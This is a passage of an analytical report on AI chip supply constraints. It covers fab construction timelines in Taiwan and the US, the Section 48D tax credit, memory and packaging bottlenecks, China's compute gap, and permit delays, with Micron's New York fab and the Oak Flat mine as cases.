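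On 4 December 2026 TSMC broke ground on its fifth Arizona fab but gave no production date. The company plans to invest $265 billion in the state, including in 10 fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre. If the fifth fab took 30 months from groundbreaking to production, it would start in mid-2029.

Intel's project in Ohio, by contrast, has fallen years behind schedule. When Intel announced the project in 2022, it expected production to start in late 2025. It now expects to finish the first fab in 2030 and start operating it in 2030 or 2031, according to Asianet Newsable's *Intel's $28B Ohio Chip Project Hits Construction Milestone After Years Of Delays*. A second fab would follow in 2032. In autumn 2026 Intel had only just installed the first major structural truss.

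Intel says it adjusts the schedule to customer demand (Vugrincic, *Slow progress continues at Intel's New Albany semiconductor fab*, August 2026). Its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, slowed the work further in 2025 and wants customers to commit before Intel builds on a large scale. No major outside customer has signed up for the Ohio factory, according to UA.News' *Intel installs first large load-bearing truss at Ohio factory*.

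Intel's decision to wait for stronger demand probably accounts for three to four years of the five-year slip in Ohio. Intel gives no breakdown, but TSMC's first Arizona fab offers a rough comparison. It took between four and five years to go from announcement to volume production. At that pace, Intel would have started production in Ohio in 2026 or 2027, one or two years late.

Intel slowed its project when demand for its manufacturing was weak, even though TSMC had more chip orders than it could fill. Intel also had less money to spend, since its manufacturing division lost about $2.1 billion in the second quarter of 2026 alone. According to James (2026), in *Intel's fab roadmap examined*, the result was that Intel cancelled fabs in three countries and then ran out of capacity.

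Another company may be able to use a half-finished site sooner than a new one. Reports in September suggested that SK Hynix might lease part of the Ohio site to make memory chips, but neither company has confirmed this.

### Builders and technicians

If one person works 2,000 hours a year, Exyte's 30–40 million hours of work for a fab would require an average of roughly 7,500 to 10,000 people over 24 months. Doing the same work in 13 months, as in Taiwan, would take about 14,000 to 18,500. Taiwanese crews probably need fewer hours, however, because they know the work. Blaschitz says their drawings leave out half the details that Western builders expect.

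The White House estimates that TSMC's expansion in Arizona supports more than 12,000 construction jobs. If everyone in those jobs worked full time on fabs of the size Exyte describes, they could complete one every 15 to 20 months. TSMC can build several fabs at once, but each then gets fewer workers unless TSMC hires more.

Fab projects compete with one another for the same specialists. According to SEMI, the industry's trade association, companies planned to start building 18 fabs worldwide in 2025. Pipefitters who can install ultra-clean gas lines are much scarcer than general builders, and a shortage of them can delay tool installation even when the rest of the building is finished.

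Running a fab takes different skills from building one. TSMC already employs more than 3,500 people in Arizona and expects 6,000 direct jobs at its first three fabs. It can train new staff while builders work on the shell, so hiring need not delay the fab if it starts early. Crews and engineers also carry experience from one fab to the next, so a company that builds continuously has an advantage over one that builds once a decade.

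### The tax credit and its deadline

Section 48D of the US tax code gives companies a tax credit for building fabs. Congress set the credit at 25% of qualifying investment in 2022 and raised it to 35% in 2025, for property that enters service after that year. On a $20 billion fab, it could be worth up to $7 billion. Under current law, construction has to begin by 31 December 2026 for a project to qualify.

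Holland & Knight's *Section 48D Deadline Is Near* explains what counts as beginning construction. A company can start significant physical work, such as pouring a foundation, or spend at least 5% of the total cost. Planning, permits and site clearing don't count. If the company finishes by the end of 2036, it automatically meets the requirement to keep the project going.

The credit therefore rewards starting early much more than finishing early. A company can pour foundations in December and take up to ten years to build the rest. Terafab's foundations and TSMC's groundbreaking in Arizona both came shortly before the deadline, but demand for AI chips would also explain the timing.

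Congress had not extended the deadline by late November. 박 (2026), in *관세로 압박하고 세액공제 연장 추진…美 반도체 투자 유치 총력*, reports that senators John Cornyn and Mark Kelly introduced a bill for a five-year extension on 19 November, which went to the Senate Finance Committee. Legal 500's *Post-Election Tax Outlook* (2026) notes that both parties support an extension but many lawmakers see little urgency. Congress could include an extension in the government funding bill due by 11 December. It also often renews expired credits retroactively, so the credit may still be renewed after the deadline.

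It is unclear how many fabs depend on the credit. Former Intel chief executive Pat Gelsinger argues that companies need long-term certainty because choosing a site, getting permits and building take years. The Cato Institute's *CHIPS Act Tax Credit* argues that most of the investment would have happened anyway, and estimates that a permanent extension could cost $125–325 billion.

Cato's argument is fairly convincing for TSMC, which has far more orders than it can fill. It is weaker for Intel, which has claimed $9.9 billion in credits and was already short of customers. Even TSMC compares offers when choosing a site. According to The Korea Times, it has told Texas officials that a local property tax break would be a deciding factor for a planned $22.6 billion fab there.

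### A schedule for a fab approved today

Suppose a company approves a leading-edge fab in December 2026. It has a site with enough water and power but still has to design the building and apply for permits. The schedule below uses Exyte's times for the period before construction, VerWey's averages for the 2010s from the start of construction to production, and Wei's one to two years for the ramp to full output.

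| Milestone | Taiwan | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Design and permit applications start | December 2026 | December 2026 |
| Construction starts | June 2027 | February 2028 |
| Production starts | March 2029 | August 2030 |
| Fab reaches full output | March 2030 to March 2031 | August 2031 to August 2032 |

If everything went as Exyte plans, the fab could start making wafers in July 2028 in Taiwan and in February 2030 in the United States. A US fab that took as long as TSMC's first one in Arizona would start production in 2031.

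A company that already had its design and permits could start building in the United States at once and begin production around June 2029. A federal law that President Trump signed on 3 December may shorten some environmental reviews (ETV Bharat, *Trump Signs Bill To Speed Up Permitting For Energy Projects*, 2026). The law would save time only if the design was ready before the permits.

Waiting for tools could also delay the factory. If a newcomer orders ASML's machines today and waits two years, they arrive in December 2028. In the United States, the building would not be ready much earlier, so the wait would add little or no delay. In Taiwan, the machines would arrive only three months before production is due to start, which is too little time to install them and qualify the line. An established customer such as TSMC can probably get them sooner.

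The US fab would also miss the tax credit, because construction would start 14 months after the deadline. To qualify without an extension, the company would have to begin significant physical work or spend 5% of the cost, about $1 billion, before the end of December.

After production starts, it would take 16 weeks to turn a wafer into finished accelerators and another three months to install them. The first chips would be running in data centres around October 2029 if they were made in Taiwan and around March 2031 if they were made in the United States. If algorithmic efficiency kept doubling every eight months, it would have improved about 10-fold by the start of production in Taiwan and about 45-fold by the start in the United States, though a chip shortage might slow that pace.

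New fabs approved today will therefore add little to the chip supply before 2029. Any fabs that open before then will come from projects already under way, such as the 3-nanometre fabs where TSMC plans to start volume production in Tainan in the first half of 2027, in Arizona in the third quarter of 2027 and in Japan in 2028.

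## Getting more chips before new factories open

Until those fabs open, extra chips must come from plants that already exist or are nearly finished. This leaves more room for growth than one would expect from the construction schedules. In a report on Huawei's chip plans, Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will ship 5.9 million AI chips in 2026, up from 4.5 million in 2025. The number of chips would rise by only 31%, but their total computing power would probably almost triple.

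### Better designs

Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's 2026 output at 23 million H100-equivalents, an average of 3.9 per chip. If Nvidia made 60% of the 13 million H100-equivalents that the industry sold in 2025, it shipped about 8 million that year, or 1.8 per chip. On these rough figures, the average Nvidia chip became about twice as powerful in a year.

Some of that gain requires extra materials, because new Nvidia generations put more silicon in each unit and use a newer manufacturing process. Other changes get more from the same area. For example, Nvidia's Rubin design moves the input and output circuits onto separate small chips, which leaves more room for arithmetic on the main ones.

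It takes more than five years to develop a technology and a product, prepare the capacity and ramp up production, according to C.C. Wei in TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). Any better design that helps before 2029 is therefore already in development, such as Nvidia's Feynman generation, which is due in 2028 and will reportedly stack one layer of processor on top of another.

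### Converting lines and raising yield

In Taiwan, TSMC is converting tools from its 5-nanometre process to the newer 3-nanometre one. It is also getting more wafers out of its existing fabs and moving work between its 7-, 5- and 3-nanometre lines.

TSMC doesn't say how many wafers this adds, but its sales give a rough idea. According to UDN, the 3-nanometre share of wafer revenue rose from 25% in the first quarter of 2026 to 33% in the third. Total revenue grew by about 30% over the same period, so 3-nanometre revenue rose by roughly 70% in six months, while 5-nanometre revenue hardly changed. Some of that increase came from higher prices and new tools rather than conversion, but it still shows how much a company can change its output while it builds new fabs.

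Each converted tool stops making 5-nanometre wafers, so conversion helps AI only if the chips TSMC gives up are worth less to AI companies than the ones it gains.

The gain from higher yield depends on how good the yield already is. A defect in the wrong place can ruin a chip, so large chips fail more often than small ones. If defects fall evenly across the wafer, the yield is:

Y = e^(−A·D)

Here A is the area of the chip and D is the number of defects per unit of area. Epoch AI gives an example in which 70% of 137-square-millimetre phone chips work. At the same defect density, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre AI chips would work. Halving the defect density would raise that to 35%, nearly tripling the number of working AI chips from the same wafers.

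A mature line has much less to gain from better yield. If 80% of its chips already work, raising that to 100% would increase output by only 25%. TSMC's yield for its largest current CoWoS packages is above 98%, according to UDN, so better yield could add at most 2% to its packaging output. Companies still learning a process, such as China's chipmakers or a newcomer like Terafab, have the most to gain.

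TSMC is now increasing production on its newest process, 2-nanometre. The process's share of TSMC's sales rose from 3% to 8% in one quarter, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). UDN reports that TSMC expects the output of its 2-nanometre family to more than double in 2027.

### Buying a plant, and the plants already on the way

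A company can skip much of the construction by buying a building. In January 2026, Micron announced that it would pay $1.8 billion for a site in Taiwan with an existing plant (Eastland, 2026, *Nvidia supplier Micron warns memory chip shortage to last beyond 2026*). Micron expects meaningful output there from the second half of 2027. The plant will make wafers of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, which companies also use to build high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

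This should take 18 to 24 months. Micron broke ground on a new site in New York in the same week and expects the first wafers there by 2030, so the purchase may save two years or more. But it adds to the world's supply of chips only if the seller was using the plant badly or not at all. Otherwise Micron's extra memory chips just replace whatever the plant made before.

Packaging plants on new sites can take about as long as a fast fab project. Micron broke ground on an HBM packaging plant in Singapore in January 2025, moved in the first tool in November 2026 and expects initial output in early 2027. Voltgrid News' *Half of Six AI Packaging Plants Target 2029* (2026) lists this plant and five others that package AI chips or make substrates, the boards that carry the finished package. The table combines these six plants with the memory and processor projects.

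| Project | Product | First output planned |
|---|---|---|
| Micron, Singapore | HBM packaging | Early 2027 |
| Ibiden, first phase | Substrates | Fiscal year 2027 |
| Micron, purchased plant in Taiwan | DRAM wafers | Second half of 2027 |
| TSMC, additional fab in Tainan | 3-nanometre wafers | First half of 2028 |
| Amkor | Advanced packaging | 2028 |
| SK Hynix, Indiana | Advanced packaging | Second half of 2029 |
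| Samsung | HBM packaging | 2029 |
| Xintec, a TSMC partner | AI chip packaging | 2029 |
| Micron, New York | DRAM wafers | By 2030 |

SK Hynix had planned to open its Indiana plant in the second half of 2028 but delayed the opening by a year. The delay won't worsen the memory shortage that Epoch AI expects to last through 2027, because even the original date was too late to help. It will matter more if demand for AI chips is still growing quickly in 2029.

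### Why doubling one stage may add nothing

Suppose the industry can make processors for 500,000 accelerators and memory for 300,000 in one month, and can package 350,000. It can finish only 300,000 accelerators. The table shows what happens when companies double the capacity of one or more of these stages (all figures in thousands).

| Change | Processors | Memory | Packaging | Finished accelerators |
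|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 300 | 350 | 300 |
| Twice the packaging | 500 | 300 | 700 | 300 |
| Twice the memory | 500 | 600 | 350 | 350 |
| Twice the memory and packaging | 500 | 600 | 700 | 500 |

Doubling packaging alone does not raise output, and doubling memory alone raises it by only 17% before packaging runs short. Doubling both raises output by two-thirds before processors become the limit.

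Designers can also relieve a shortage by using less of the scarce part. If they put six memory stacks in each accelerator instead of eight, the same memory supply is enough for 400,000 accelerators. Output rises to 350,000 without a new memory plant, though each accelerator has less memory.

### Which stage is short now

Memory and packaging are probably what limits AI accelerators today. In July 2026 Wei said packaging was so tight that it limited his customers' growth. He welcomed a rival packaging technology from Intel because it would help TSMC sell more wafers. That would be true only if TSMC could make more accelerator wafers than the industry could package. In October, TSMC said demand for its packaging was still strong.

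The evidence for a memory shortage is at least as good. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia takes about 52% of the world's HBM, more than any other company. Yet Nvidia is cutting the memory in its next flagship chip, Rubin Ultra, because of high costs and limited supply. Early reports put the chip's memory at about 1,000 gigabytes, and Nvidia is now considering versions with as little as 192. Given how strong its competition is, Nvidia would be unlikely to do this if it could buy enough memory at a reasonable price.

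Epoch AI's figures also allow a rough estimate of the world's HBM supply. If all 5.9 million of Nvidia's 2026 chips carried 288 gigabytes, like the B300, they would need 1.7 billion gigabytes. That would be 52% of the world's supply, which implies a total of about 3.3 billion gigabytes, enough for 11 million such chips.

Leading-edge wafers are also in short supply, partly because AI agents need many general-purpose processors (CPUs) as well as accelerators. CPUs are made with the same advanced processes but usually don't need HBM. Wei says that TSMC is dividing its wafers between CPUs and accelerators to keep the two in balance. If memory and packaging became plentiful, the supply of wafers would probably soon limit accelerator production too.

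In October Wei still described the gap between supply and demand as large, according to UDN's *台積：獲利能力沒上限 AI供需缺口仍大將全力擴產* (2026). Orders can exaggerate the gap, because customers who fear a shortage ask for more than they need. Wei joked in July that every customer tells him the truth, but all the truths together are not the truth. TSMC therefore checks the progress of its customers' data centres to make sure its chips don't end up in storage.

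Lithography machines, which pattern the wafers with light, don't seem to be holding back TSMC now. The company says it plans with its tool suppliers well in advance and foresees no bottlenecks in its expansion. An analyst on the July call mentioned that ASML, which makes the machines, had just announced more capacity for 2028. The machines are more likely to limit how many fabs the whole industry can equip later in the decade, especially if newcomers place large orders.

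### How phones and PCs lost their memory

The fastest way to get more AI chips is to take capacity from other products. Epoch AI assumes about five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing an AI chip, so a memory maker that switches wafers to HBM can increase AI chip output within the same year.

Memory makers have done this on a large scale. Micron's head of operations, Manish Bhatia, said in January that HBM was using so much of the industry's capacity that it left a "tremendous shortage" for phones and PCs. Micron had already decided to shut down Crucial, its consumer memory brand, to prioritize large customers such as Nvidia. One B300 has as much memory as 36 phones with 8 gigabytes each.

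Phone and PC makers soon lowered their expectations. In December 2025, Counterpoint Research forecast that the shortage would reduce smartphone shipments by 2.1% in 2026. A month later, the Chinese phone makers Xiaomi, Oppo and Transsion were reportedly cutting their targets because of rising memory costs, Oppo by up to 20%, according to Eastland. Dell and other PC makers also warned that the shortage was likely to affect them. These are early forecasts and targets, so sales could fall by more or less.

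Memory prices rose while phone makers cut their targets, which suggests that supply was the main problem. Weak demand alone would have made memory cheaper. But a weak economy may explain some of the trouble. Wei said in July that economic uncertainty, as well as rising component prices, was hurting the market for consumer products.

Phone makers did better in the market for processors than in the market for memory, where AI buyers outbid them. Smartphones brought in 21% of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Toyo Keizai's *半導体TSMCの売上高が予想上限を超え､10～12月期も2桁増収へ…AI需要は｢減速の兆しなし｣* (2026), and smartphone revenue rose 10% from the previous quarter. High-performance computing, the category that includes AI, brought in 68%. So TSMC still had enough advanced wafers to sell more to both groups.

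AI companies can't repeat this move many times. In 2025 they used only about 12% of advanced processors, so in theory they could have expanded eightfold by taking the rest. They probably have less room in memory, where HBM already takes a large part of the industry's capacity. Phone and PC makers have started to reserve memory beyond 2026, so some of what is left will no longer be for sale. Nvidia's plan to put less memory in its chips shows that AI buyers are already running short of memory.

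### How fast the stock of AI compute is growing

Despite these shortages, the world's stock of AI compute has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022, with a 90% range of 2.7 to 4.1, according to Epoch AI's January 2026 estimate in *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months*. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* found that companies installed 2.7 times as much new compute in 2025 as in 2024.

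Growth in 2026 is probably a little slower but still fast. Nvidia's 23 million H100-equivalents alone would more than double the 20 million that chip companies had sold by the end of 2025. If annual sales across all companies grow by a factor of 2.5, as they have in recent years, companies will sell about 32 million in 2026. That would bring the cumulative total to 52 million, 2.6 times the total a year earlier.

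The factories therefore limit the growth of AI compute, but it is still growing very fast. Without the shortages, the stock of chips would presumably have grown even faster, since demand for tokens seems to be rising about three times as fast as the capacity to produce them. The limit will constrain an AI company that had planned on ten times as much compute by next year. But a forecaster who assumes a fixed stock of chips until new fabs open will underestimate the stock by a factor of 2.6 after one year.

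A single company's compute can also grow faster than the world total for a while. OpenAI's compute grew 4.4 times in 2025, from 386,000 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. That gave it about 8.5% of the world's stock. If OpenAI kept growing at that rate while the total grew 2.6 times a year, it would need every AI chip in the world within five years. Its growth would have to slow well before then, unless the factories sped up.

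Fast growth also depends on chip designs continuing to improve. Nvidia is shipping only 31% more chips this year, and much of the rest of its growth comes from more powerful ones. If designs stopped improving, the stock of computing power would grow much more slowly, even with every factory at full output.

### Ample power and too few chips in China

Chips and electricity are both scarce in many countries, so it is hard to tell which one limits AI. China has plenty of electricity, which makes the effect of a chip shortage easier to see there.

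Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest AI data centres. Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* that it has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the campus at 81,000 H100-equivalents, running on 170 megawatts. Epoch AI expects its power to roughly double to 351 megawatts by early 2028, but its computing capacity to grow by only 74%, to 141,000 H100-equivalents.

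Epoch AI worked this out largely from satellite images. It measured the cooling equipment to estimate how much heat the buildings can shed, and from that how much power the chips can use. It checked the result against the size of the site's substation and backup generators, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*. The number of chips is less certain than the power, because it also depends on which chips Huawei installed and how full the racks are.

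Less efficient chips also offset some of China's advantage in power. Xataka reports that Nvidia's latest chips are about 2.5 times as energy-efficient as Huawei's, so a Chinese data centre with the same power as an American one would have about 40% of its compute.

China can also build data centres quickly. *We Visited China's Stargate in Inner Mongolia* (Tan, Eliahou Ontiveros et al., 2026) describes a tour of a campus called Galaxy, where the developer delivered the first 120 megawatts within a year at a fifth of US costs. The surrounding zone had nearly 30,000 construction workers on 22 data centre projects.

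Huawei's total production is stronger evidence of how much compute China has than any single campus, since Huawei could be spreading its chips over many sites. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, which is less than 4% of Nvidia's output.

Huawei's scarcest input is high-bandwidth memory (HBM). SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, would have capacity for 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, of which Huawei's chips would need at most 20,000. But Epoch AI estimates that China's own HBM is enough for only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips. Another 510,000 rely on foreign memory that Chinese companies stockpiled or smuggled. Huawei gives the remaining 750,000 a slower kind of memory, which suits only some AI work.

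The stockpile will probably run out this year. If Huawei then had only Chinese HBM, its output would stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028, even though the memory maker CXMT is likely to raise its HBM capacity from 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 two years later. In Epoch AI's breakdown of the gap, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as China can make for Huawei and gets 2.7 times as much compute from each gigabyte, which puts it almost 200 times ahead. By 2028 Nvidia's lead in memory shrinks to 11 times, but its lead in compute per gigabyte grows to 9 times, so it would still be about 100 times ahead.

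Export policy causes much of this shortage. US controls keep China from buying foreign HBM and the most advanced lithography machines, and Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese versions of those machines until after 2030. Washington could relieve the shortage much faster than Chinese factories could. If it allowed three million of Nvidia's older H200 chips into China in one year, they would provide more computing power than China could produce itself until 2028 or 2029, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*.

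## Estimating permit delays for factories, mines and data centres

A company building a large factory in the United States needs approval from federal, state and local agencies. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Draft Environmental Impact Statement for Micron Semiconductor Manufacturing Project* (2025) lists 34 major permits, approvals and consultations for the memory-chip complex that Micron is building in Clay, New York. They include a federal permit to fill wetlands and the town's approval of the site plan. The number of permits is a poor predictor of the delay, because agencies can work on many of them at once while the company designs the factory.

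### The approvals and their order

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their decisions. A private factory needs a NEPA review only if it depends on a "major federal action", such as a subsidy, a federal permit or a transfer of federal land.

NIST's *The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) and the CHIPS Act* describes three levels of review. Agencies can exclude types of action that normally have little effect. If they are unsure about the effects, they write a short environmental assessment. If they expect significant effects, they write a full environmental impact statement, which ends in a record of decision.

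The level of environmental review greatly affects timing. VerWey cites White House data showing that 1,276 full environmental impact statements from 2010 to 2018 took 4.5 years on average. The data cover all kinds of projects, so the average is only a rough guide for fabs. For Micron's fab in Idaho, next to its existing research site, the government started with the shorter environmental assessment and published NIST's *Draft Environmental Assessment* in July 2024.

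Factories that emit a lot of pollution also need an air permit under the Clean Air Act. State agencies usually handle the application, and the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can review the draft permit. According to VerWey, a 2017 White House report found that getting the permit took 12–18 months for some large projects. The EPA later set itself a goal of six months. The Army Corps of Engineers issues permits to fill wetlands. States issue most of the permits for taking water, discharging wastewater and storing hazardous chemicals.

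The environmental review generally comes first, because the other agencies rely on its findings. Permits to clear the site come next, and a company may not need some other permits until it installs equipment or starts production. The town of Clay also had to change the zoning and approve the site plan.

Large factories and data centres also need a grid connection. Engineers first study whether the power lines can carry the extra load, and the utility may then have to build a substation. The agencies that reviewed Micron's project had no authority over regional power planning, so they could approve the factory before anyone had settled where all its electricity would come from.

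### When a permit delays a project

The critical path is the chain of steps that sets a project's finish date. A permit delays the project only if it lies on that path. The delay it adds is:

delay = max(0, P − R)

Here P is the month the permit arrives, and R is the month the company would otherwise be ready for the work the permit allows.

Suppose a company needs 14 months to design a fab, as in Exyte's US schedule, and an agency needs 12 months to issue the air permit. If the company applies at the start, the permit adds no delay. If the agency needs design details that are ready only in month 6, the permit arrives in month 18 and adds four months. Cutting the permit time to 8 months would remove that delay. Cutting it to 2 months would save no more time, because the design would still take until month 14.

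This calculation can miss part of the effect. A company that doubts it will get a permit may put off its design work or equipment orders, so R gets later along with P. The permit then seems to cause no delay, although it has slowed everything else.

A short permit delay can also become a long one when work is restricted to certain seasons. Micron had to clear trees in Clay before endangered Indiana bats returned to roost in April, according to WRVO's *Micron environmental report gets final approval, but construction could be delayed* (2025). If the permits had arrived a few months later, Micron might have had to wait until the bats left again.

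### Micron's factory in New York

Micron announced its plan for four fabs in Clay in 2022 and broke ground more than three years later.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2022 | Micron announces the project |
| July 2023 | Onondaga County's development agency begins the state review |
| December 2023 | The agency decides what the review will cover |
| March 2024 | The Army Corps of Engineers gives notice of the federal review |
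| December 2024 | The Commerce Department awards Micron up to $6.2 billion for New York and Idaho |
| June 2025 | Draft environmental impact statement |
| November 2025 | The county agency accepts the final statement |
| December 2025 | State wetland and water permits, federal record of decision |
| January 2026 | Groundbreaking |
| March and April 2026 | Air and wastewater permits |
| July 2026 | First concrete |
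| 2030 | First wafers expected |

The state and federal reviews together took 29 months. The federal part took 21 months, less than half of the 4.5-year average. The longest stage, from deciding what to cover to producing the draft statement, took 18 months. Much of that work is research and writing, which AI might speed up.

The review delayed the groundbreaking. In November 2025 Micron said it would start preparing the site as soon as permits allowed, and it broke ground a month after the federal decision. Evertiq's *Micron to break ground on New York megafab* (2026) also links the date to the end of the reviews.

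A reasonable guess is that the review delayed construction by about a year. If Micron had begun its design in July 2023 and needed 14 months, it could have started building in September 2024, 15 months before the federal decision. If it had waited for its federal award anyway, it would have started in December 2024, 12 months before the decision. The delay was shorter if Micron was in no hurry to finish its design.

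The air and wastewater permits probably added little or nothing to the delay. New York was still taking comments on the draft air permit when it issued the wetland permits, according to *DEC clears path for Micron project in Central New York* (2025). TechSpot's *Lawsuit claims Micron's $100 billion New York chip fab could discharge* (2026) dates the air permit to 31 March and the wastewater permit to 10 April. Both came after the groundbreaking but about three months before the first concrete was poured.

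Most of the later slip in Micron's schedule has little to do with permits. The company had planned to build the first fab between the fourth quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2028. Construction Briefing's *Construction of semiconductor fabs on Micron’s $100bn campus faces two-year delay* gives the revised dates as the second quarter of 2026 and the third quarter of 2030. The start moved by six months and the finish by 27. The planned construction period grew from 30 months to 51, which accounts for the other 21 months.

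Micron said it based the new schedule on how long other companies took to build new US fabs, and labour shortages are one reason they took so long. But there are also signs that Micron chose some of the delay. Micron and the government changed their funding agreement to let the company start its first two fabs up to two years later. Micron also sped up a second fab in Idaho and moved part of its subsidy there, according to Tom's Hardware (2025). Construction Dive puts the amount moved at $1.2 billion.

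In July 2026 Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, said that the company had gained three months on its schedule in six months because the memory market was booming (WRVO's *Micron celebrates faster-than-expected progress at Clay chip fab plant* (2026)). *Micron pours first concrete at $100B New York chip fab* (Obando, 2026) likewise reported that the project was more than a quarter ahead of its schedule, which had planned a start in late 2026 or early 2027. But the final environmental statement had given a mid-2026 start, and by that schedule Micron was only about on time.

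Reports also differ on when the fab will start production. WRVO gave 2028 or 2029, and *4년 기다린 마이크론 뉴욕 메가팹…2029년부터 D램 생산* (박, 2026) gave 2029. *Albany just ran its first wafers on a new chipmaking tool* (2026) reported that, as of December, Micron still expected the first wafers in 2030.

The first fab should eventually make 13,000 DRAM wafers each week. At full output, a year's delay would mean about 680,000 fewer wafers. According to the Commerce Department's draft, all four fabs together would make about 12% of the world's DRAM, so one fab would make about 3%. Losing that share would be noticeable during a memory shortage, but too small a loss to hold back AI by itself. Permit delays would matter much more if they held up many fabs at once.

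### What the review is for

The fabs will destroy about 200 acres (80 hectares) of wetlands, and Micron has offered to create twice as much elsewhere, according to Buley. The state's permits require six projects that create, restore or improve wetlands. Richard Smardon, a founding member of the New York State Wetland Forum, still worries about the cumulative effect of building on so many wetlands.

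The review also led to plans to protect neighbours from noise. The draft statement predicted excessive noise at 51 of the 138 nearest homes and other sensitive places, including a nursing home. Micron proposed noise barriers and enclosures for its rooftop equipment to bring the noise below the limit. It would have had less reason to pay for these if it hadn't had to measure the noise.

Opponents consider the review inadequate. The advocacy group Jobs to Move America (2025) submitted comments from specialists in hazardous waste, climate, wetlands and flooding. In January, it and a local group petitioned a court to annul the county's acceptance of the final statement (*Verified Petition*, 2026). In July, the two groups filed another lawsuit, claiming that the factory could discharge PFAS, often called "forever chemicals" because they break down extremely slowly, into the Oneida River.

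The PFAS claim is the best argument for taking time over a permit, because a river may stay polluted for decades, while a factory can make up a year's lost production later. The argument is stronger for the wastewater permit, which limits what the factory may discharge, than for long reviews in general.

So far the lawsuits haven't stopped the work, and Micron poured its first concrete while the January case was still pending. But if a court annulled an approval, the permit could again hold up the project after the company had spent billions of dollars.

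### TSMC's complaint about permits and labour

TSMC had aimed to put at least 30% of its most advanced capacity in the United States. At the company's shareholders' meeting in June, TSMC's chief, C.C. Wei, said this goal was slipping out of reach because environmental permits were slow and skilled construction workers were scarce (Cabili, 2026, *TSMC chief says AI chip demand will outpace supply for years*).

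Wei's complaint is somewhat credible because TSMC has more experience building advanced fabs in the US than most companies. But he didn't say how much of the delay came from permits and how much from labour. If labour is the tighter limit, faster permits would help little. Taiwan's law against using TSMC's newest process abroad also makes the goal harder to reach, whatever US agencies do.

### A copper mine on sacred land

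Permits and lawsuits can take far longer for a mine. Resolution Copper, a joint venture of Rio Tinto and BHP, wants to mine one of North America's largest copper deposits, at Oak Flat in Arizona. The San Carlos Apache and other Native American peoples have held ceremonies there for centuries. The company plans to tunnel beneath the ore and let it collapse, which would eventually leave a crater about 1,000 feet (300 metres) deep and nearly two miles (3 km) across, according to *9th Circuit rejects Oak Flat rehearing*.

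Part of the deposit lay under national forest. In 2014 Congress ordered the government to swap this land for other land the company owned. The Forest Service wrote an environmental impact statement, and opponents have challenged the swap in court since 2021. The Supreme Court turned them down in May and October 2025, according to Angelus News' *Mining that will destroy site sacred to Native Americans to proceed*.

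A separate emergency injunction blocked the swap from the summer of 2025 until March 2026. A federal appeals court then lifted it, and the government handed over the land (WTOP's *Apache women seek court intervention as federal land is turned over* (2026)). In September the full appeals court refused to rehear the case (Center for Biological Diversity's *Appeals Court Declines to Reconsider Oak Flat Land Transfer* (2026)), though eleven judges disagreed. At least one other lawsuit continues.

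The land swap took more than 11 years, but the injunction accounts for well under a year of that. Lawsuits can't explain the period before 2021 either. The swap was clearly on the critical path, because Rio Tinto couldn't test parts of the ore until it had access. The company has now started a $500 million drilling programme, which it must finish before it can set dates for construction and production, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *US appeals court declines to revisit Oak Flat land transfer*.

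An earlier transfer would have brought the drilling forward, but it wouldn't have produced copper quickly. A White House report cited by VerWey gives at least ten years as a reasonable benchmark for developing such projects, not counting the time for permits. Resolution could eventually supply over a quarter of US copper demand, but it is very unlikely to supply any this decade.

Both sides have a strong case. The company's president, Vicky Peacey, points to an extensive review, consultation with tribes and support from three presidential administrations. The appeals court accepted that the mine would destroy sacred sites but found that Congress had chosen to allow it. More wetlands or noise barriers can't make up for the loss of a sacred place, so a faster review would not have settled the dispute.

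### Data centres that fell behind

In April 2026, Bloomberg reported that a third to a half of the US data centres planned for that year would probably be late or cancelled. According to TechRadar's summary of the report, *If one piece of your supply chain is delayed*, developers had planned 12–16 gigawatts of capacity but were building only 5, or 31–42% of the total.

TechRadar mentions scarce chips, limited electricity and local opposition, but doesn't say how many projects each delayed. Permits shouldn't be blamed for the whole shortfall, because developers had announced many of these projects without starting any physical work, and some may never have had the money or customers to go ahead.

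*AI infrastructure faces four hurdles* (Liu, 2026) reports on an October industry forum where research firms named power and the grid, construction speed, immature technology and funding as the main obstacles. Permits can slow both grid connections and construction, but the firms did not list them separately.

The wait for a grid connection is partly administrative and partly physical. A faster study can connect a data centre sooner if the existing lines have spare capacity, but if the utility has to build a substation or a new line, the data centre still has to wait for equipment and builders. Some developers therefore plan to build their own power plants or pay for the grid connection themselves.

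Local opposition can stop a project that has everything else it needs. Residents object to noise, environmental damage and the project's demand for energy. A developer can move to another town, but it may then have to apply again for permits and a grid connection.

A late data centre reduces the world's AI compute only if it leaves chips with nowhere to run. As long as memory and packaging limit the supply of accelerators, companies can send them to sites that are ready. If too few sites are ready, chips sit in storage, and power or permits become the bottleneck. TSMC checks on its customers' data centres, which suggests that it takes this risk seriously.

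### Reforms and their effects

The Building CHIPS in America Act of 2024 exempted some chip projects from review under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA). A subsidy for these projects no longer counts as a major federal action, so they can avoid a review that only the subsidy would have triggered.

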